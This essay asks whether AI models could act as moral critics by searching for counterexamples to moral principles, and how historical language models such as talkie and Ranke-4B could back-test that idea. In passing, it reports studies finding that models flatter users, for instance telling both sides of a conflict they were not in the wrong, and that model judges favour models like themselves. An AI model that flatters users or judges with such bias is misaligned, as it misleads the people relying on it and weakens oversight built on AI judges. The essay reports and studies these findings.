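The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford raises a related worry about scientific theories in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He points out that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. He argues from historical cases that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence just as well, and infers that present scientists probably fail in the same way.

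Charles Darwin, for example, thought that each part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because they develop from the same inherited material, which is closer to what biologists now believe.

Mizrahi, in *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, applies the same reasoning to philosophy. Past philosophers failed to think of serious objections to their views, so present philosophers probably do too. He adds that answering objections to a claim is not the same as giving evidence for it. That is true when someone chooses which objections to answer, as Aquinas often did. But if many able critics have looked for a flaw and would probably have found one if it existed, their failure is some evidence for the claim.

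In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi uses the parallel to argue against Stanford, not to persuade us to give up philosophy. If unconceived objections are a good reason to doubt philosophical views, they are also a reason to doubt Stanford's view of science, which is itself philosophical. The argument has a similar problem in ethics. It does not tell us which principles to doubt most, because there may be objections nobody has thought of to any principle we now hold, including abolition.

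It is also unclear what counts as failing to think of something. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* raises the problem of which alternatives are relevant, since scientists fail to think of countless unimportant theories. Gregory and Bodin, among others, had thought of relevant objections to slavery, but few readers took them seriously. Stanford's argument better fits cases where people lacked a workable alternative, as when judges could not see how to convict murderers without torture.

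In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén replies to Stanford that the chance of an undiscovered rival depends on how the scientific community works and how long the theory has been around. The same seems true of moral principles. A principle that many kinds of people have freely criticized for fifty years may deserve more trust than one that a few monks have discussed for a thousand years.

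### Would our own society be an exception?

Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing that affects a great many victims and for which much of society shares responsibility. He says that almost every past society practised oppressive discrimination, started unnecessary wars or tortured people, and that many who took part sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves for giving up human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people. Williams infers that we probably have serious blind spots too, since we are in much the same position as these past societies.

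One can object that this argument relies on famous failures. People remember slavery and the burning of heretics, but tend to forget the bad moral arguments that critics disposed of within a year. Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute over the "pessimistic induction", the argument that most successful scientific theories of the past turned out to be false, so ours will too. Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, argues that this is a fallacy if read as a generalisation from past cases.

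To estimate b from history, we would need a list of false principles that people had seriously examined and a count of how many survived. The famous cases give too high a figure because they leave out the false principles that people quickly rejected. But any list we could make would also leave out the false principles we still believe, which would make the figure too low. Nobody can say which error is bigger.

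We also lack a count of the principles that lasted and that people still accept. If learned Europeans in 1500 held thirty well-examined principles and we have since rejected six, one in five has failed, but if they held three hundred, only one in fifty has. Williams doesn't give a count, and says that he is not a historian and is largely going on his own impression. A reliable count would be hard to make, because one can divide principles up in so many ways. The doctrine that a captor may enslave his prisoner could count as one principle, or as four if we separate capturing, keeping, selling and inheriting slaves.

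Adding principles such as "Do not murder people for money" would not help much. That principle has lasted for thousands of years, but hardly anyone has tried to refute it, so its survival is little evidence of how well criticism works. A fair count would include only principles that had serious critics.

These objections weaken an estimate of b more than they weaken Williams's conclusion. He claims only that nearly every society has got at least one important thing badly wrong, which could be true even if 98 per cent of each society's principles were sound. His argument gives us good reason to think that we are making a serious mistake somewhere, but little reason to doubt any particular principle.

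Magnus (2009) also draws a limited conclusion from Stanford's argument, that it justifies doubts about some scientific theories but not all. It might make sense to treat moral principles the same way, with a higher b for those that let powerful people do as they like to others.

### Smyth's demand for an explanation

The natural reply to Williams is that our methods have improved, because we have free speech, universal education, modern science and our ancestors' mistakes to learn from. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth thinks a reply like this needs more support than people usually give it. In *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, he argues that if many people have disagreed with us about morality, we cannot claim to be reliable unless we can explain why they went wrong and we did not.

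His example is a woman called Suzy who thinks a stick in an aquarium is bent and trusts her belief because human eyesight is generally reliable. If a thousand people with normal sight agree with her and one does not, she has little to worry about. But if she then meets ten thousand who think the stick is straight, she can no longer appeal to eyesight, because they used it too. She has to find a relevant difference between their situation and hers.

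Smyth says a good explanation of past moral error must not apply equally to us and must fit a wide range of actual errors. He thinks the usual explanations fail at least one of these tests.

One popular explanation is that our ancestors had their facts wrong, for example about whether women are rational. Smyth replies that people often adopt such beliefs because of their moral views. Someone disgusted by cockroaches may say we should exterminate them because they spread disease, but he would probably still want them dead if he learned that they don't. Thornwell, for example, defended slavery even though he accepted that Black and white people had common ancestors.

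Others blame self-interest, class or religion for the moral principles we now reject. Smyth agrees that these explain much of past moral belief, but he sees no evidence that we have escaped them. He traces modern belief in equality partly to the Christian idea that all souls are equal before God. He also cites the political theorist Judith Shklar, who described liberalism as a response by the lower and middle classes to the threat of terror from their rulers. If class interest makes moral beliefs unreliable, ours may be unreliable too.

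Another suggestion is that our ancestors reasoned less consistently than we do. Peter Singer argued that if we would rescue a child drowning in front of us, we should also help a starving child far away, because distance makes no moral difference. Smyth points out that people in many past societies thought distance did matter, so they could neglect the distant child without contradicting themselves.

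His demand is probably too strong as a general rule. In 1990 the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained a puzzle based on a game show. A player picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. She said the player should switch to the remaining door, which wins two times out of three. Thousands of readers, including many with doctorates, wrote to tell her she was wrong. They could have found out she was right by playing the game a few hundred times, without knowing why so many people got it wrong. But moral principles have no such independent check, so in ethics explaining other people's errors may be the best check we have.

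The most promising explanation is that the people a principle harmed now have a say in whether others accept it. Enslaved people could not sit on the Council of the Indies, and women could not vote on women's suffrage. Today women and the descendants of enslaved people write laws and teach philosophy. This difference between us and our ancestors explains more than one of their errors, and it is a good reason to think that b has fallen for principles about how to treat other adults in our own society. Animals and people not yet born still have no say, and poor foreigners have little, so we have little reason to think that we are better placed than the Romans to judge principles about them.

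### A 64 per cent chance of at least one error

Williams also argues, without relying on history, that a society can go badly wrong in so many ways that it would be surprising if ours had avoided them all. We might be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms children, how harshly to punish criminals, or what we owe the poor and future generations. On many of these questions we could be wrong in either direction. If abortion is as bad as murder, the United States has permitted the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If it is harmless, a great many women have given up their plans and raised children because their society wrongly taught them that they should.

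Suppose there are twenty such possible errors, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being real. The chance that we have avoided them all is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent, so there is about a 64 per cent chance that we are making at least one. In the model of criticism, if we began at even odds and b were 0.05, we could be at most about 95 per cent confident in a principle. So even if blind spots were that rare, a society with twenty well-tested principles would probably have at least one wrong.

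The argument's weakest assumption is that the errors are independent. If all twenty depended on one shared assumption, there would be a 5 per cent chance of making all twenty errors and a 95 per cent chance of making none. If half of each 5 per cent risk came from such an assumption and the rest was independent, the chance of at least one error would be 42 per cent. The expected number of errors is one in all these cases.

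Williams thinks his figures are conservative, partly because some of the errors exclude each other, such as punishing too harshly and punishing too leniently. This does raise the figure, but only from 64 to 65 per cent even if all twenty errors come in such pairs. It matters much more whether each item deserves a 5 per cent chance. Dividing one doubt into several items makes the list longer but gives no more reason to worry.

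### What Williams thinks we should do

If we are probably doing something terrible but don't know what it is, Williams doesn't think that playing safe works as a general policy, though it can make sense in a single case. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter could stop eating them, for example. But a country that avoids wars to be safe may be abandoning people to a tyrant, and money spent on protecting the environment can't be spent on feeding the hungry. Doing as little as possible wouldn't be safe either, because we may have duties to help people. And nobody can take precautions against an error that nobody has thought of.

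He recommends that society prepare to recognise the error, whatever it turns out to be, and to stop committing it. To recognise it sooner, he wants faster progress in ethics and the sciences, and better ways of spreading what experts learn. He argues that if we might be doing something as bad as slavery, this preparation is worth sacrifices on the scale of a war. He suggests considering a more austere way of life, less privacy so that social scientists can collect more data, and less medical spending on the suffering of the old and dying, if these would speed up progress.

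The last two suggestions look like things a later generation might be ashamed of. Williams admits that some of his measures could turn out to be wrong and need reversing, but thinks the risk may be worth taking. More knowledge also might not have helped much with slavery, since people ignored Bodin's objection for so long.

His advice about being able to stop is more persuasive. He wants societies to save money for moral emergencies, as they do for military ones, because reform is expensive. If people decided that eating meat was wrong, for example, about half a million American meat workers would need new jobs. The history of abolition supports him, since a poorer country than Britain could not have afforded to compensate its slave-owners.

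Williams also warns against laws that are hard to undo. In 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. The states did not ratify it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might one day have discovered they were wrong.

A society that can change its rules easily can also change them for the worse. After Nat Turner's revolt in 1831, several Southern states quickly passed new laws that made slaves' lives harder. Williams's best answer is the sunset clause, which he recommends for ordinary laws. It makes a law expire after a set time unless people who have lived under it vote to keep it, which gives them a chance to drop a bad reform as well as a bad tradition.

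## Would AI critics share the assumptions of their time?

Williams hoped that faster progress in ethics would help a society notice its moral errors sooner. AI systems could speed up criticism by looking for counterexamples, since they can write thousands of cases in an afternoon. This would provide an almost unlimited supply of critics, but in the earlier model of criticism, extra critics add little if they share a blind spot.

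An AI counterexample search starts from a stated principle and goes roughly as follows:

1. A model proposes cases that the principle covers, preferably ones where it might give the wrong answer.
2. A model or a person works out what the principle implies about each case.
3. Another model, or a person, judges the case without seeing what the principle implies.
4. If the judgement conflicts with the principle's verdict, the case counts against the principle. Someone then decides whether to reject the principle, amend it or distrust the judgement.

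This is reflective equilibrium with a machine supplying the cases and often the judgements too.

### An imagined search in 1650

Suppose scholars in 1650 had an AI critic trained on the books of their day and gave it the principle "People may enslave captives taken in a just war."

The first model proposes a few hundred cases. Many are about innocent people, such as a farmer who never fought, a traveller whom soldiers seized by mistake, or the newborn child of a captive woman. Writers of the period worried about such people, so the model's training data contains a lot about them. The model is less likely to propose the case that Montesquieu's argument later supplied, in which a soldier joins an unjust invasion, surrenders, and becomes his captor's slave. In 1650 that is the textbook example of legitimate slavery, so a model looking for difficult cases would probably skip it, and the best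 counterexample might never reach the judge.

Whoever writes up a case decides which facts to mention. A description from 1650 might list a captured woman along with the cattle and furniture, and leave out that she is pregnant. Modern tests of language models have a similar weakness. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the models' moral competence and found that almost all used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant features.

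At the second step, the principle doesn't settle the newborn child's status, because it is about captives taken in war and nobody took this child in a war. Reaching a verdict requires another premise. A lawyer in 1650 would add the Roman rule that a child has its mother's status, perhaps without noticing that he had added anything. With that rule, the principle implies that the child is a slave.

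Current models are also imperfect at connecting premises to conclusions. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by giving them either the premises or the conclusion of a well-known moral argument and asking for the rest. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of the shortfall came from the format, since five mostly newer models reached 0.65 to 0.68 when the instructions suited them. Removing the passage that contained the argument barely lowered scores and sometimes raised them. This suggests that the models remembered the argument from their training, which they could not do with a case nobody had written about.

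In the third step, the judge reads that a woman captured in a just war has given birth in her captor's house, and must decide whether he may keep the child as a slave. A judge with the assumptions of 1650 says yes, because the captor could have killed the mother, in which case the child would not exist, and because, as Grotius argued, he is paying for the child's food. This judgement agrees with what the principle implies, so the principle survives. If the scholars try ten thousand variations, with twins, sickly babies and free fathers, every result will favour the principle.

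Suppose instead that the judge anticipates Locke and says that the child has done nothing to lose its freedom. The scholars can resolve this conflict at the fourth step by dropping the Roman rule about mothers and keeping the principle for adults who fought, which is roughly Locke's position. The search would have improved their theory of slavery, but the theory would still allow a captor to own a captive.

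A current model would reject the child's enslavement at once. But it has learned from two centuries of writing against slavery, so its answer doesn't show that the procedure can find errors that most people still make. Testing models trained only on old texts would be fairer.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

One precaution is to use models from several companies, but this helps only if their mistakes differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent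 by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if they are independent, so simple agreement can be misleading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this in a comparison of 130 models. It too found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also favoured models like themselves. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model scored higher against an answer key. This is a good reason to hide the other models' answers from the judge in a counterexample search.

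Some of this similarity may come from the questions. Many models will pick a tempting wrong answer, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the right answer.

Two studies from 2026 estimate how much a panel of models is worth. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as those of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

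independent judges. As the panel grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.39 even a huge panel is worth only about 2.6 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how sentences relate, for example whether one follows from another. He compared their answers with the majority view of a hundred people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses, using one general set of examples and one about safety.

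| Panel | Task | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | Relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | General responses | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three | Safety | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small open ones | General responses | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
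| The same eleven | Safety | 11 | 0.25 | 3.1 |

The three leading models come from rival companies, but together they are worth less than one and a half independent judges. Adding small open models helps, because their errors are largely unrelated to those of the leading models. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so some of their independence may come from making more mistakes of their own, which does little to help find an error that everyone else has missed. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models on the general examples and slightly more accurate on the safety examples.

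### Do they propose the same cases?

A search also needs varied cases. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected fifty responses from each of 25 models to each of a hundred open-ended requests. The average similarity in meaning between different models' responses, as scored by software, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in most of their responses.

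Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a topic and a format. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team compared the models with people. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett did, using standard creativity tasks, and found that models' responses were much more alike than people's.

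Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from fifteen newer models. About 80 per cent of the responses used a river, but the full set contained 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once. The researchers also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. A counterexample search should therefore probably ask for fifty different cases at once, not for one case fifty times. In 1650, a model that gave one case at a time would mostly have produced cases of innocent captives.

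### Do they make the same moral judgements?

Most of these studies count errors against an answer key. Ethics has no such key, so researchers can measure how often models agree with one another and with people, but not how often they share a moral mistake.

The best recent comparison is by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They gave 500 short moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and had three people answer each one. Two models gave the same verdict 91 per cent of the time on average, and two people 88 per cent. The larger difference was in the reasons. When models and people said which of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, made an action wrong, the overlap was 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people. (An overlap of 1 would mean that they always chose exactly the same principles.)

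People therefore agreed on verdicts almost as often as the models did, but more often for different reasons. Critics who reach the same verdict for different reasons are more likely to disagree about an unusual case, and a search depends on such disagreements. But only five people took part, and the researchers chose short, clear questions, so the human figures may not hold more widely. In an earlier study, *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues compared seven models, most of them from 2024. They found that the models generally reached the same ethical decisions but ranked moral considerations differently. Neuman and colleagues assumed that all seven had learned from much the same text, so they expected most differences to come from what companies do after the main training.

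Other work finds more variety. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies give different weight to values such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. But compared with a sample of American adults, most of them give more weight to the values that liberals stress and less to those that conservatives stress, and this gap grows as models become more capable. A panel of such models might be slow to see the arguments Burke would have made for an old custom.

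*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model may respond to one kind of change in a case much as people do, but respond quite differently to another. It also finds that the Claude 4.5 and GPT models gave far fewer evenly balanced verdicts than people did. Such overconfidence could hide the doubtful cases that most need review.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested thirteen openly available models in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and found that their verdicts also varied a good deal with the language, while their reasoning varied less. Searching in several languages may be an easy way to get more disagreement. But the models only partly reflected the norms of the people who speak those languages, so asking a model in Hindi is a poor substitute for asking people in India.

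### What models have read, and what their makers want

Models have some advantages over the critics of the past. Their training data includes Gregory of Nyssa's attack on slavery as well as Aristotle's defense of it, and Indian writers who condemned killing animals as well as Europeans who did not. Nobody can excommunicate or deport a model for its criticism. A model also has no property or income that depends on the practices it judges, though its developer could lose customers over what it says.

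A critic can read the right objection and ignore it, as Grotius did with Bodin's. Censorship can also affect models indirectly, because they learn mostly from what people have dared to publish. A training set of every book in print in 1800 would not have included Bentham's unpublished essay on sex between men.

After a model learns from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples and ratings that reflect what people now consider acceptable, which could make it unwilling to question current moral opinion. In a small informal test of this, an experimenter asked three Claude models and two OpenAI models for present-day taboos that might deserve questioning. The prompt used the example of Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed for atheism in 1689. The experimenter ran it ten times on each model and marked each answer as a real taboo, a mistake or a repeat. One rule of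 thumb was whether they would feel uncomfortable posting the statement on Twitter.

The models found real taboos much of the time, but they also made some odd mistakes. In an earlier version of the test, one model claimed it was taboo to say that a person can have a deeper relationship with another person than with a dog. The result is encouraging, but one person did all the scoring, and ten runs are too few to rank the models. Some answers may have come from lists of taboos in the training text. Naming a taboo is also much easier than working out whether it is mistaken. Someone in 1650 could have known it was shocking to call slavery unjust and still have thought slavery was just.

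In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. Claude may reach new and controversial conclusions when discussing ethics, but when it acts, it should keep closely to basic norms that most people share. If its reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those norms, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems.

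This rule is sensible for a system that acts on behalf of millions of people, because a clever argument for doing something terrible is usually a bad one. It is less helpful for a critic, because it would have given a model built in 1650 reason to distrust any argument that nobody may own a captive.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, says they should by default present the main views on disputed moral questions without taking sides, but should say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. A model that followed this guidance as the judge in a counterexample search would condemn slavery, but on questions that people still dispute it would often give no verdict that could conflict with the principle. The person running the search can insist on an answer, but then has to avoid hinting at which one they want.

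AI models tend to agree with their users, which makes it harder to use them as critics. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues described personal conflicts to eleven models, first from one side and then from the other. In 48 per cent of cases the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. A model could easily agree in the same way with a scholar who hopes his principle will survive.

The way researchers measure moral competence may add to the problem. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or people recruited online. Only ten assessed whether a judgement was reasonable even if it did not match the standard. If developers in 1650 had used learned opinion as their standard, a model would have scored lower for judging that the captive's child was free.

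## Can models trained only on old texts show whether AI testing would have worked?

Researchers could back-test an AI counterexample search. They would train a model only on texts written before people rejected a moral principle, ask it to find the fault in that principle, and compare its answer with what critics later said. The term comes from trading, where a back-test applies a rule for buying shares to old prices, using only what people knew at the time, and checks how the chosen shares did.

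The test needs a historical language model, meaning one trained only, or mainly, on text from a past period. Telling a current model that the year is 1650 does not remove what it learned from later writers such as Montesquieu. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, compares such a model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed.

### Nine centuries of values in *ProgressGym*

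Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made an early attempt to build a set of historical models. They worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences would spread today's moral mistakes and make them harder to correct. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English, and trained two models for each of the nine centuries, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and more of them usually make it more capable.)

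To measure a model's values, they asked it about 5,100 questions and reduced the answers to a profile of 19 numbers. One question describes a student who has missed a graded assignment, and asks whether to accept this or tell the professor a lie about a family tragedy. The historical models then stood in for the people of each century in three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, an AI model learns the preferences of one century after another. It scores well if its profile stays close to that of each century's historical model.
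- PG-Predict gives it the same lessons, but later centuries count for more in the score, so it should gain by anticipating how values will change.
- In PG-Coevolve, the model that stands in for the public also learns from the AI model's answers, as real people might. The score depends on whether the public's values still develop as they did in history.

Qiu and colleagues compared a method that copies each century's preferences with methods that extend past trends. If the sixteenth-century model favored one of two answers to a question and the seventeenth-century model favored the other, the simplest trend method predicts that the eighteenth century will favor the second answer even more strongly. The table gives each method's best score.

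| Task | Full marks | Copying the present | Straight-line trend, one century ahead | Curved trend, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| PG-Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| PG-Coevolve | 45 | 38.6 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

The method that scored best at predicting future values copied existing values without forecasting any change. With the weaker of two training techniques, however, the curved trend scored 29.5 and copying scored 23.3. Some combinations damaged the models so badly that they could no longer answer questions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

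The scores also look better than they are. Each score is the cosine of the angle between two profiles, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. But the profiles are mostly sums of probabilities, which cannot be negative, so even quite different profiles tend to score high. Suppose one model chooses honesty over loyalty 60 per cent of the time and another does so 40 per cent of the time. They disagree about which matters more, yet the cosine between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) is 0.92. The best PG-Follow score works out at 0.88 per century. It is hard to say how good that is, because the results compare the methods only with one another and not with a model that learned nothing.

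All eighteen models also started from Llama 3, which Meta had trained on modern text. The thirteenth-century model had therefore been trained on later writers such as Montesquieu before it was trained on thirteenth-century texts. Its answer to a question about God and the King describes what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a person from the thirteenth century. Qiu and colleagues found that the models' worldviews drifted apart over the centuries, while their answers about basic moral concerns such as harm and fairness stayed much the same. They suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the models may have inherited these similar answers from Llama. Another modern model had cleaned the old texts and put archaic English into modern English, so where a writer of 1650 used "servant" for a slave, it had to either keep "servant" or change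 it to "slave".

The larger problem for a back-test is that these tasks measure which answers a model prefers, so a model could move from the values of 1700 to those of 1900 without producing a single argument against slavery. Qiu and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, noting that new moral concepts seem to drive much of moral progress and that extending a trend may not produce them.

Studies of how words change have a similar limit. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues measure how closely over 20,000 concepts were linked to moral words such as "bad" across 150 years of American English. This can show roughly when people began to treat smoking as a moral matter, but not whether anyone had a good argument against smoking.

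### Ranke-4B, talkie and other models trained from scratch

Starting from a modern model is much cheaper than training a new one, so Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether this approach is good enough. They first asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914 in the same style. A program that estimates when a text was written dated most of the results to around the present, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help.

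Next they trained a smaller version of GPT-4o further on passages from the period. The program could not distinguish its output from real period writing, but the experts could. When shown four answers to the same question, three by models and one from a real book, the experts picked the real one 56 per cent of the time and the retrained model's 30 per cent. A small model called GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, also matched the period's style, though its writing was less coherent. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start.

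Several groups have now done this on a larger scale. Most of the figures in the table come from *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

| Model | Parameters | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1899 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 |
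| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | From 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 |

Göttlich and colleagues, a team in Zurich, named Ranke-4B after the historian Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to describe the past as it actually was. They train each version only on text from before its cut-off date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, and knew of no larger model of this kind. They hoped to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that summer, but there is no sign of it yet. TypewriterLM came out in June, and the Polish models and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese, came out in October.

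Nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of these models can find the fault in a moral principle. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its experiment, 240 people predicted whether a model would call morally disputed situations good, bad or neither. Some predicted talkie's answers and the rest predicted GPT-5.5's. Those who predicted talkie's answers became less inclined to think that past generations were more moral. This finding is about the participants and doesn't show how well talkie reasons.

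A model trained only on old texts may not reason well enough for a back-test. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, finds that one such model, talkie, has trouble even with fill-in-the-blank questions when it has to write its own answers, while the latest reasoning models answer over 90 per cent correctly. However, talkie beat GPT-4o at writing passages to fit a historical setting. Such a model might miss the fault in a principle because it could not follow the argument, regardless of what it assumed about slavery.

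### How the present gets into talkie

Collections of old text are hard to keep free of later writing. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms, but an earlier version could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The released version can still reproduce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

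In a Hacker News discussion of this risk (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), DGoettlich, one of Ranke-4B's developers, described the team's precautions. They drop documents with doubtful dates, assume the latest date when several are possible, and check that the model learns facts from before the cut-off but not after it.

These checks will catch leaked facts, such as the name of a later president, more easily than leaked moral opinions. If a Victorian editor of Grotius added a footnote calling the chapter on slavery a disgrace, the footnote might contain no checkable fact, but a model could still learn the opinion from it.

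Modern models also helped to train talkie. To make it conversational, Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well talkie followed instructions, and talkie practised conversation with Claude Opus 4.6. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour more modern. After such training, an earlier version answered in the style of internet lists. If training can pass on a judge's style, it might also pass on some of the judge's moral views.

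Researchers could avoid this by using the version of talkie from before this training, which only continues whatever text they give it. They might write the opening of a disputation in the style of Aquinas, who listed the objections to a thesis before answering them, and let the model write the objections.

The old books also come from a narrow group of people. The historian Benjamin Breen describes some informal tests of talkie in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. He asked a hundred copies what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. When he asked seventy copies about themselves, the personas in their answers were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and had occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman.

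A lopsided record would ruin a survey of what people thought in 1860, but it matters less for a back-test, because an AI critic built in 1650 would have been trained on much the same record. A worse problem is that people today decide which old books to scan. If libraries digitise a rare sermon against slavery before ten ordinary defences of it, the model's training text will contain a larger share of dissent than a reader of the time would have seen.

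For slavery, all these problems are secondary, because every model in the table was trained on texts written after people had begun to challenge it. The training data for a model with a 1913 cut-off includes Montesquieu, Douglass and the Thirteenth Amendment. Even TimeCapsuleLLM, trained only on texts published in London, uses texts that start in 1800, when Parliament had been debating the slave trade for over ten years.

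talkie is better placed to examine the natural-law principle about sex, since the first extracts from Bentham's writings on sex between men appeared in print in 1931, just after its cut-off. But Edward Carpenter and others had defended homosexuality in print by then. The principle is also still in dispute, so there is no agreed answer to mark talkie against.

### A back-test for slavery

A sound test for slavery might go as follows:

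1. Researchers train a model only on text from before 1748, when Montesquieu's book came out.
2. Before running anything, they write down which premise the model ought to question and what would count as questioning it.
3. They give the model the principle that captors may enslave people they take in a just war, and ask for its twenty strongest counterexamples.
4. They ask the same question, in the same words, about principles that people still accept and about some that people had already rejected by 1748.
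5. Graders who do not know which model wrote an answer compare it with what later critics said.

Texts from before the cut-off still include those of Gregory of Nyssa and Bodin, who objected to slavery itself. Researchers could therefore train one model with their attacks on slavery and another without those attacks or other writers' quotations of them. Underwood and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for studying whether a group of novelists changed opinions about marriage.

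Researchers would write down the premise Grotius and Locke shared, that someone who may kill a captive may enslave him instead. An answer would count if it argued that the right to kill ends when the enemy surrenders, or if it described a guilty invader whose captor still may not enslave him. Describing an innocent farmer would not count, because critics before 1748 had already described many such people. This rule and the limit of twenty answers would help prevent researchers from searching through ten thousand answers until they found one that looked a little like Montesquieu's.

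The accepted principles show whether the model can tell good rules from bad ones. They might include "Parents must feed their children" and "A person may use force against someone who is trying to murder him." Suppose that the model objects to 60 per cent of the principles that people later rejected. If it also objects to half of those they still accept, an objection should raise our confidence that a principle is false only from 50 to 55 per cent. If it objects to just 5 per cent of them, our confidence should rise to 92 per cent. (Some of the accepted principles may be false too, which would make the model look worse than it is.)

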